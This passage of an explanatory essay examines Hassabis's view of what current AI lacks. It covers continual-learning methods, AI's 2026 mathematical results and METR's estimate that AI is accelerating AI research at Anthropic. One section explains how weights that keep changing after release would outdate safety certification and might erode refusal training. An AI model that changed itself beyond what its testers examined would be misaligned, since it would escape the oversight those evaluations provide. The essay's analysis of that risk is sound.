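That spring made it harder for the model to learn when facts changed. The researchers collected facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested whether the model learned the new versions without damaging its knowledge of unchanged facts. The method with the spring struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts but reached only 0.24, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of reinforcement learning gained less, about 1.6 points out of 100 on average, but without the same damage. The researchers call the failure to replace outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing".

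Another test asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains at most a faint signal, so the model has to learn from many of them. Rewriting the instructions made predictions for later years less accurate. The method with the spring raised accuracy on later years from about 50%, which is chance, to about 62%, although few later years were left to test by the end of the sequence. The reinforcement learning that had worked best with changed facts did badly here, because noisy results led to rewards for wrong answers.

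The results were different for agents carrying out chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model on records of a stronger agent's work raised its success on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

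The researchers conclude that notes alone are not enough in most of these situations. This supports Hassabis, but most of their tests used one small model and didn't let it reason before answering. Epoch AI's results show how much the value of notes depends on the model using them. The researchers' finding that continual learning is several different problems is more likely to remain true than their conclusion about notes. A system has to keep some old knowledge, replace the rest and ignore a lot of noise, and a method that does one of these well may do another badly.

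### Networks designed to keep learning

Google researchers have tried changing the network itself. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's LLMs to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Nothing an LLM reads in its context window changes its weights.

An earlier Google design called Titans contains a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads. For each piece of text, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return the value when given the key. In the simplest case, where all three are single numbers, one update is

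M ← M − η(Mk − v)k

If M is 3, k is 1 and v is 5, the memory returns 3 when it should return 5. With a learning rate η of 0.5, the update moves M to 4, halfway to the right answer. Ordinary training makes the same kind of adjustment, but here it happens while the model is in use.

Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in a design called Hope, which adds a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 2,000, the fast block changes four times for each change in the slow one. When new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slow one may still contain it and can pass it back. In an ordinary transformer, the part that processes the context responds to every token, while the blocks that store long-term knowledge never change after training.

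The researchers converted two Llama 3 models to this design and gave them classification tasks that kept adding new categories, such as types of question that bank customers ask. Hope was more accurate than both elastic weight consolidation and an ordinary model that used only its context. However, sorting customers' questions is much easier than learning a job, and other tests exposed a weakness. The table shows how often different designs, trained separately for this comparison, found information hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens.

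| What the model had to find | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A number | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| A long identifier | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| The right line among many similar ones | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Apart from the passkey test, the transformer did much better. It can look back at every token, while Titans and Hope have to compress what they read into a memory of limited size, which loses exact details. Hassabis wants a system that stores only the important things, but a system can't always tell in advance that an identifier will be important. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's way of reading the context, and added only the blocks with different speeds, scored 60.8% on the hardest of these tests, almost the same as the transformer. This fits his expectation that a breakthrough would be added to today's foundation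 models rather than replace them.

A change in the weights also has to last. In one version of Hope, the faster blocks return to their starting values when their stretch of text ends. Test-time training, a related method, adjusts some of a model's weights to suit an input before the model answers. The version tested in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* resets those weights before the next input. Its accuracy on the share-price task averaged 46.9% and never clearly moved away from the starting level. A saved note can outlast such a change, so whether the weights change is too crude a test of continual learning.

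Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to change a model lastingly. It gives the model a large set of memory slots and trains only the few that a new piece of text uses. This is the two-weight solution on a large scale, since the update doesn't change the slots that hold most of the old knowledge. It should work best for separate facts, because a new skill that draws on many slots at once would be harder to isolate.

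### Deployed models and their test results

Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that in February 2026 Hassabis was still describing current systems as "frozen" before their release. Since then, none of the leading laboratories appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it. They release new models often, and their agents keep notes, but the technique Hassabis asked for in Davos is still being researched. *CLaaS* describes one way to offer this technique as a service, by collecting an agent's experience in use and replaying it to update the weights through reinforcement learning.

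Even a method that worked perfectly would create a safety problem. Before a release, testers check whether a model helps with dangerous requests or deceives its users, and their results apply to the weights they tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the file that its developer released. That may help with software that depends on the file, but anything the model learns must change some of its answers, which are what the safety tests examined. In both of the experiments on facts, training on a few new facts also damaged unrelated knowledge. Such training might also weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, although neither team tested this. If a model changed every day and a thorough test took two weeks,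 every finished test would describe a model two weeks out of date. Notes can change an agent's behaviour too, but a developer can read them, or delete them to get back the model that the testers examined.

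## Whether AI is creative in science

In January 2026, Hassabis treated originality as a separate gap from the ability to keep learning. He told Kantrowitz that an AGI would have to solve conjectures, which are mathematical statements that people suspect are true but haven't proved, and also come up with "a breakthrough conjecture", which he considered much harder. Telecomlive's *AGI should lead to fresh understanding of how the world works* (2026) summarised another Davos interview, in which he said that AGI should generate new theories.

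AI systems were then beginning to solve Erdős problems, more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some minor and others famous. Hassabis told Kantrowitz it was good that AI was solving them, but that this was "far, far from" true invention, or from what Srinivasa Ramanujan could do. Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, wrote down formulas that astonished experts, often without the intermediate steps.

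Hassabis claimed that posing a great question is harder than answering one, and that AI couldn't yet pose one. He did not say that AI would never do so or that it couldn't solve hard problems, so in principle an AI could solve every open problem in mathematics without proving him wrong.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing for this kind of creativity by training a model only on what people knew before a certain date, "say 1911", and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by itself. He described the test at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on 17 February 2026 (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He called this a true test of a full AGI and thought AI was still a few years from passing it. (The transcript dates the theory to 1950, an obvious slip for 1915.)

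In an earlier version, from his conversation with Manyika, the cut-off is 1910. The journal issue is dated winter and spring 2026, but Hassabis mentions Gemini's Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 as recent, so he probably gave this version in the second half of 2025. In January 2025 he had spoken only of discovering relativity with the information Einstein had, without giving a date or saying which of Einstein's two theories he meant.

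The choice of theory changes the test a good deal. Special relativity, from 1905, would need an earlier cut-off, and other physicists had already worked out much of its mathematics. For general relativity, a model with a 1910 cut-off would start with special relativity, Einstein's 1907 insight that a person in free fall feels no weight, and Hermann Minkowski's 1908 geometry of space and time. With a cut-off at the end of 1911, it would also have Einstein's first calculation of how much the sun bends starlight, which gave about half the right amount. The model would be finishing work that Einstein had begun, but this would still be extremely hard. Einstein needed until November 1915 and had to learn a branch of geometry that few physicists knew.

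The model would also have a way to check its answer. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit slowly turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits it completes in a century.

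A program could therefore generate thousands of candidate theories and keep those that correctly predicted Mercury's orbit. Hassabis told Manyika that present methods suit problems with a clear objective, and matching the orbit would be one. The search might still fail, because many wrong theories can also be adjusted to give the observed 43 arcseconds per century. But if it succeeded, the model would pass the test with a smaller intuitive leap than Hassabis has in mind.

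The test would be hard to run fairly. A million digitised books from before 1911, at 100,000 words each, would yield roughly 130 billion tokens, while today's models train on trillions, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data. Later knowledge could also leak in through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. After the main training, the model would have to be taught to answer questions by people who already know about general relativity. Even asking it to think about gravity and geometry together would be a large hint.

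Relativity is also only one case, and Hassabis told Manyika that he would want to see several examples of invention before even considering a system a candidate for AGI. The mathematician David Hilbert reached very similar equations in the same month as Einstein, after discussing the problem with him, but almost every other physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test despite having general intelligence. The test fits Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI, which covers everything any human mind has done, but it gives little evidence of whether a model thinks as well as a typical scientist.

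In the same conversation he said the answer for current models was "clearly no", but he cited no attempt to run the test. Unsolved problems provide a cleaner test, because the training data cannot contain an answer that nobody has found.

### A year of solved problems

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI was doing significant mathematical research on its own, and gives the unit distance problem as an example. Erdős posed this major problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In August an OpenAI model solved ten major open problems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

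On 6 October OpenAI released another 372 mathematical results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said almost all of them came from a single AI agent with a single prompt. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made substantial progress on roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, too little to pay for the enormous teams of agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

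Many mathematicians learned of the release from colleagues' messages. Xiaolei Wu, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked at the group theory section and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". He had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave of results by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had four. djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching until one turns up. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

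So AI can solve problems that mathematicians consider important, using several kinds of argument. But the count can't show whether AI poses good problems. A problem gets into the top 100 because people have discussed it for years, so every problem on the list came from a person.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year concerns the prime numbers. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes there are below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis limits the error in that estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

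OpenAI's October release included a weaker version, in which no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had tried for over a century to prove any limit of this kind, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty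 of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Nobody has understood the whole proof, so it is hard to say what is new in the method. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This suggests that Claude combined known theory on a scale that no person could manage. A proof of that length may well contain new ideas too, and other number theorists are discussing what they could lead to.

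Riemann posed the problem, and Alpöge chose to work on it and guided Claude repeatedly over several months. Alpöge gave Claude more credit than himself, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026). But it is hard to separate a model's ideas from those of an expert who has worked with it for so long. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI has solved in its *Open Problems* list, credits AI with a solution only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. Epoch refused to count one result because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The October results are less famous than the Riemann proof but are better evidence about creativity, because they came from a single prompt, which leaves much less room for human ideas.

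The proof could still be creative even though nobody can read it. Mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, in papers totaling tens of thousands of pages. No person had ever fully understood that proof either, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An AI company translated it into Lean in the autumn and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

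### Expected and unexpected answers

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, each is a sum of n! products, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when n = 20. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or a few thousand when n = 20. The new theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

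Leslie Valiant raised the question in the late 1970s. Nearly everyone in the field expected this answer, but it was hard to prove. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the proof "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Another old question is how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for n-by-n tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen surprised people by finding a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually.

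Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI model proved the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, which can be very large, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns would take a trillion steps by the school method, about three billion with an exponent of 2.37, and one billion with 9/4. An exponent of 2 would have reduced this to a hundred million.

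OpenAI determined the exponent in two stages. In October it published a faster method, which showed that the exponent is at most 9/4. People had been looking for faster methods since Strassen. In November it released a paper with a different kind of argument, which proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Without that proof, researchers who believed the exponent was 2 could have kept looking for faster methods indefinitely.

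An unexpected answer doesn't by itself prove creativity, because any system that could find a correct proof would have found that the exponent is 9/4. But a model that mainly repeated the opinions in its training data would have kept trying to prove it was 2. The result is therefore evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what experts already think.

### Whether the methods are new

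The mathematician Roman Sauer has a trick for studying manifolds, spaces that look flat up close, as the Earth's surface does. He replaces the manifold with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. The trick had already worked for him in several unexpected places. In October he found it in an OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", as he wrote to Proofs and Prompts. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

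Sauer invented the trick, but the model found a use for it that Sauer had missed. Much of human mathematics consists of finding new uses for known tricks. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Hassabis told his audience in Bengaluru that many of the best modern inventions will come from combining two or more subjects, and encouraged students to look for analogies between them. By that standard, the October results include real inventions.

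AI looks less creative in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists want to find its rational solutions, where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution. Drawing more lines in this way generates all the others. The curve has rank 1 because a single starting point is enough. Roughly speaking, a curve of rank 30 needs thirty starting points.

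The last human advance in the record for the most complicated curve had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. In September, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the record within days, with curves of rank 30 and 31. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li announced a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

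Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that these AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI made the search much faster but did not supply the main idea. The deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit is still open, and a faster search can raise the record many times without answering it.

Some mathematicians set a higher bar for a new method. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that his most valuable work was a set of definitions. One of them became the "magic ingredient" in his solution to a classical problem, and that solution made his name. He calls his problem-solving self a "social parasite" on the self who wrote the definitions. Other mathematicians later used the language of those definitions in a 700-page book.

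If Bessis is right, the sign to look for is mathematicians adopting a concept from the AI proofs for other purposes. Two months is too short to expect this. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do "all sorts of new things" with them. He may well be right, but until someone does such things, the evidence that AI can invent powerful new methods is weaker than the evidence that it can find surprising uses for old ones.

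### Posing a question worth asking

When Manyika asked what current AI lacked, Hassabis said it would be much harder for an AI to come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis than to solve a difficult problem. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, but none has posed anything like it, so his comparison is still untested.

Posing the Riemann hypothesis, though, took less effort than proving it. Riemann stated it in a paper of about eight pages, where he said he had put the proof aside after a few brief attempts. The proof took another 167 years. Hassabis's claim makes more sense if "harder" means rarer. Many mathematicians can solve a difficult problem, but very few have posed one that occupied others for a century. Even this comparison depends on hindsight, since people remember the great conjectures and forget the thousands that turned out to be false or dull.

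Machines have been able to produce conjectures for years. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, reminded Hassabis of the Ramanujan Machine, a program built to imitate Ramanujan's intuition. It searches for formulas that agree with a famous constant to many decimal places. One of its discoveries was

e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1 / (5 − 2 / (6 − 3 / (7 − …)))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Both sides come to 3.784. This is a true and rather pretty formula that nobody had asked for, but it didn't change how mathematicians think about e. Generating new statements is evidently easy compared with picking out the few that matter.

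LLMs must do some of this picking when they solve problems. A long proof is built from smaller statements, called lemmas, and whoever writes the proof has to guess which lemmas would help before proving them. The model behind the October results had to make many such guesses. This is real conjecturing, and it makes the line between solving problems and posing them less sharp than Hassabis suggests. But a lemma only has to be useful for a goal that someone else has chosen, whereas a mathematician who poses a great problem has to judge what is worth knowing.

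Hassabis and Rangarajan both called this judgement "taste". Rangarajan doubted that ordinary training would produce it, because rewarding a model for what human raters like tends to average their preferences. He proposed instead that an LLM learn as the apprentice of a single great scientist. Hassabis thought that people develop taste only by doing research, and that machines would probably need to run their own experiments. He admitted that taste was "a little bit mysterious".

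Taste is hard to train mainly because it is hard to score. Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct, but no equivalent tool can check whether a question is interesting. Mathematicians can partly judge a conjecture by what would follow from it. They value the unproven Riemann hypothesis, for example, largely because they have shown that it would imply many other theorems. Developers could similarly reward a model for conjectures that would settle many other open questions. This reward would miss questions that open up an entirely new subject, but it might produce better conjectures than asking people which ones they like.

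If an AI had posed a problem as good as the Riemann hypothesis in October, mathematicians might need years to recognize how good it was, so the lack of a celebrated AI conjecture by December is weak evidence that AI can't produce one. The lack may also reflect what companies ask AI to do, since OpenAI gave its model thousands of existing problems to solve and got solutions.

Mathematicians had asked for the answers in OpenAI's release when they published the problems, although a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, who quotes the statement, compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. An AI that met Hassabis's standard would produce work that nobody had asked for.

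Other mathematicians come closer to Hassabis's own point. Nicholas Williams wrote to Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be". He felt, with some sadness, that problem-solving ability no longer set mathematicians apart. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't bear on whether AI is creative, because a new idea would be just as original if no human ever understood it.

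This question may soon become more pressing because good problems could run short. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that AI is mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He also fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. If AI can solve most of the good problems it gets, progress will depend on how quickly people or machines can think of new ones.

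### Ideas that need a laboratory

Hassabis said in Davos that natural science would be harder to automate than mathematics because experiments take time. The events of 2026 fit this well. The Lean community checked the Riemann proof within a day. Hassabis told an audience in Bengaluru that developing a new drug takes ten years on average, and that predicting a protein's shape with AlphaFold is only a small part of the work. He hopes to shorten the process to months or even weeks.

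AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's combination of LLMs and evolutionary methods, relies heavily on quick checking. A second program has to score every version the LLM proposes, and the system can try an enormous number of versions because scoring each one is almost immediate. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for this case since 1969.

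Google's AI co-scientist, a team of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, has no such score. Its best-known success came before its release in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how a family of genetic parasites spreads between different species of bacteria. They had spent about a decade on the question and confirmed the answer in the laboratory, but had not yet published it. Two days later, the co-scientist's top hypothesis matched theirs. The parasites take tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

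This is a small version of the Einstein test, and it has the same weaknesses. The system had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had reported that these parasites take tails from viruses. The remaining step, that the parasites use tails from many different viruses to reach new hosts, was smaller than the headlines suggested. The researchers had also chosen the question and knew it had a good answer. The result shows that an AI can reach a correct, unpublished biological hypothesis, which is useful to a working scientist but isn't a new theory of biology.

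Hassabis's own remedy for slow experiments is another kind of world model. He told Manyika that he has dreamed for more than twenty years of a "virtual cell", a simulation realistic enough for scientists to run most experiments on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. AlphaFold 3 can predict how pairs of molecules interact, but a cell contains long chains of such interactions, so a virtual cell is still far off. A working one would let AI systems test biological hypotheses on a computer, somewhat as Lean lets them check mathematical proofs, though a simulation can be wrong in ways that a proof checker is designed to rule out.

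A lack of confirmed AI theories in natural science could mean that models have no good ideas, or that nobody has had time to test them. Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of general relativity at once, but even he had to wait until the eclipse of 1919 for astronomers to confirm that the sun bends starlight as he had predicted.

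## Whether scale and AI-run research could supply what is missing

AI research has an advantage over biology and physics because most of its experiments run on computers. Someone with a new way to train a small model can often find out within a day or two whether it works. If AI systems can do this research themselves, they might find whatever today's models lack without a human breakthrough. Dario Amodei's argument on the Davos panel leads to this conclusion, although he was mainly explaining why he expected powerful AI so soon.

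### The self-improvement loop

Amodei expected companies to make models that are good at coding and AI research, use them to build the next generation faster, and repeat the process. He said some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. But in the World Economic Forum's transcript, he also admitted that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips and training models.

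Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce a new model: six for research and programming, and six for training runs and waiting for chips. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the company needs 6.6 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even instant research would only double its speed. To do better, the AI would have to find methods that need less training or fewer chips.

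Hassabis could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, but expected hardware tests and hard-to-check results to slow it elsewhere. In the fuller transcript that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*, he also raised the "more theoretical" question of how much of natural science could be solved with engineering and mathematics. If an AI could solve a biological problem from existing data, slow experiments would matter less. Amodei thought their disagreement about dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop".

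By Hassabis's own standard, much of the research on LLMs should be relatively easy to automate, because a benchmark can score a new training method automatically, much as a test can check a program.

### What "scaling" includes

People also disagree about whether AI companies could reach AGI by scaling alone, but they use "scaling" to mean different things. It can mean training a larger network on more text during pre-training, the main stage, doing more reinforcement learning afterwards, or letting a model think for longer before it answers. Some speakers, including Hassabis, also count improvements in method.

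Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these kinds of scaling have different effects. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability index is Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests.

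| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost equally good pre-training, so o3's lead of 22 points must come mostly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. GPT-4.5 is much better at predicting text, but it beats GPT-4o by only 10 points. Better pre-training does help, but in this comparison it helped less than reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

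More data doesn't guarantee a better model either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

Scale and innovation are also hard to separate, because some inventions work much better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives estimates for the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. In a very small training run of about 10¹⁵ operations, using the transformer instead of the LSTM was equivalent to having about six times as much computation. The estimate rises to 28 times at 10¹⁷ operations and 91 times at the scale at which the transformer's inventors introduced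 it. A researcher with a small computer would have seen a useful improvement, but not a breakthrough.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes between scaling, "evolutions" of present methods, and "paradigm shifts" such as completely new designs. It reports a "relatively broad consensus" that present methods are not enough for AGI. It classes continual learning as an evolution and world models as both an evolution and a paradigm shift, since a reliable world model might emerge inside an ordinary model or might require a new design that represents the world explicitly. So even if Hassabis is right that something is missing, supplying it may not require a breakthrough.

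His claim is testable if "scaling" means putting more computation and data into the methods that leading models already used in January 2026. Those methods were next-token prediction, reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering, and weights that stay fixed after release. If a larger system built with them met his definition of AGI, he would be wrong. He would be right if the first AGI depended on one or two new techniques, and otherwise identical systems without them fell well short. Developers might also reach AGI through hundreds of small improvements, none of them decisive. In that case, scaling alone would not have been enough, but no single breakthrough would have made the difference either.

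### Where recent gains came from

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although some were the best available at the time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many used far fewer.

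The figure covers only the run that produced each model, not the experiments before it. Companies use a great deal of computation to find out which training methods work, and Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His evidence also comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which he published in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that companies use pre-training loss to help set limits on AI development, and Kaplan was arguing that loss alone misses too much.

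"Algorithmic progress" can include better data as well as better model designs and training techniques. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of published training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. Cleaning up a dataset is an improvement in method, but few people would call it a breakthrough. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the balance may differ for leading models.

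Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the price-performance of hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and methods become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply to growth of about 11-fold a year. Methods account for 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3 / log 11.25), or 58% using a newer estimate that their efficiency grows sixfold. These shares are close to Hassabis's description of his laboratory's effort as half scaling and half innovation. But Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many small changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

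Pre-training is also still improving. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored clearly higher on the index than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Amodei predicts a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has looked directly for this speedup at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees there and examined data on unreleased models, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

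Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

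Progress can accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of Epoch's index nearly doubled in April 2024, around when reasoning models and more reinforcement learning arrived. METR's comparison period begins just before then, so the new acceleration is in addition to that one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the new acceleration.

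The main weakness is that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

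If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose growth in training computation and better methods used to contribute one unit of progress each per year. To double the total from two units to four while computation still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra's simple model of how quickly researchers find better methods is

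rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up.

The square root is an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that shortages of computation or human labour could slow the loop if AI can't substitute for them. In the extreme case, a thousand AI researchers would produce no more than a hundred would, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

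METR's result is good evidence that Amodei's loop has started. It is much weaker evidence of progress on Hassabis's list, because the index measures performance on well-specified tasks. A model could score many points higher without getting any better at loading a washing machine or remembering last month's work.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research requires choosing which experiments are worth running as well as running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make that choice on eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same second model wrote and ran the code in every test. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

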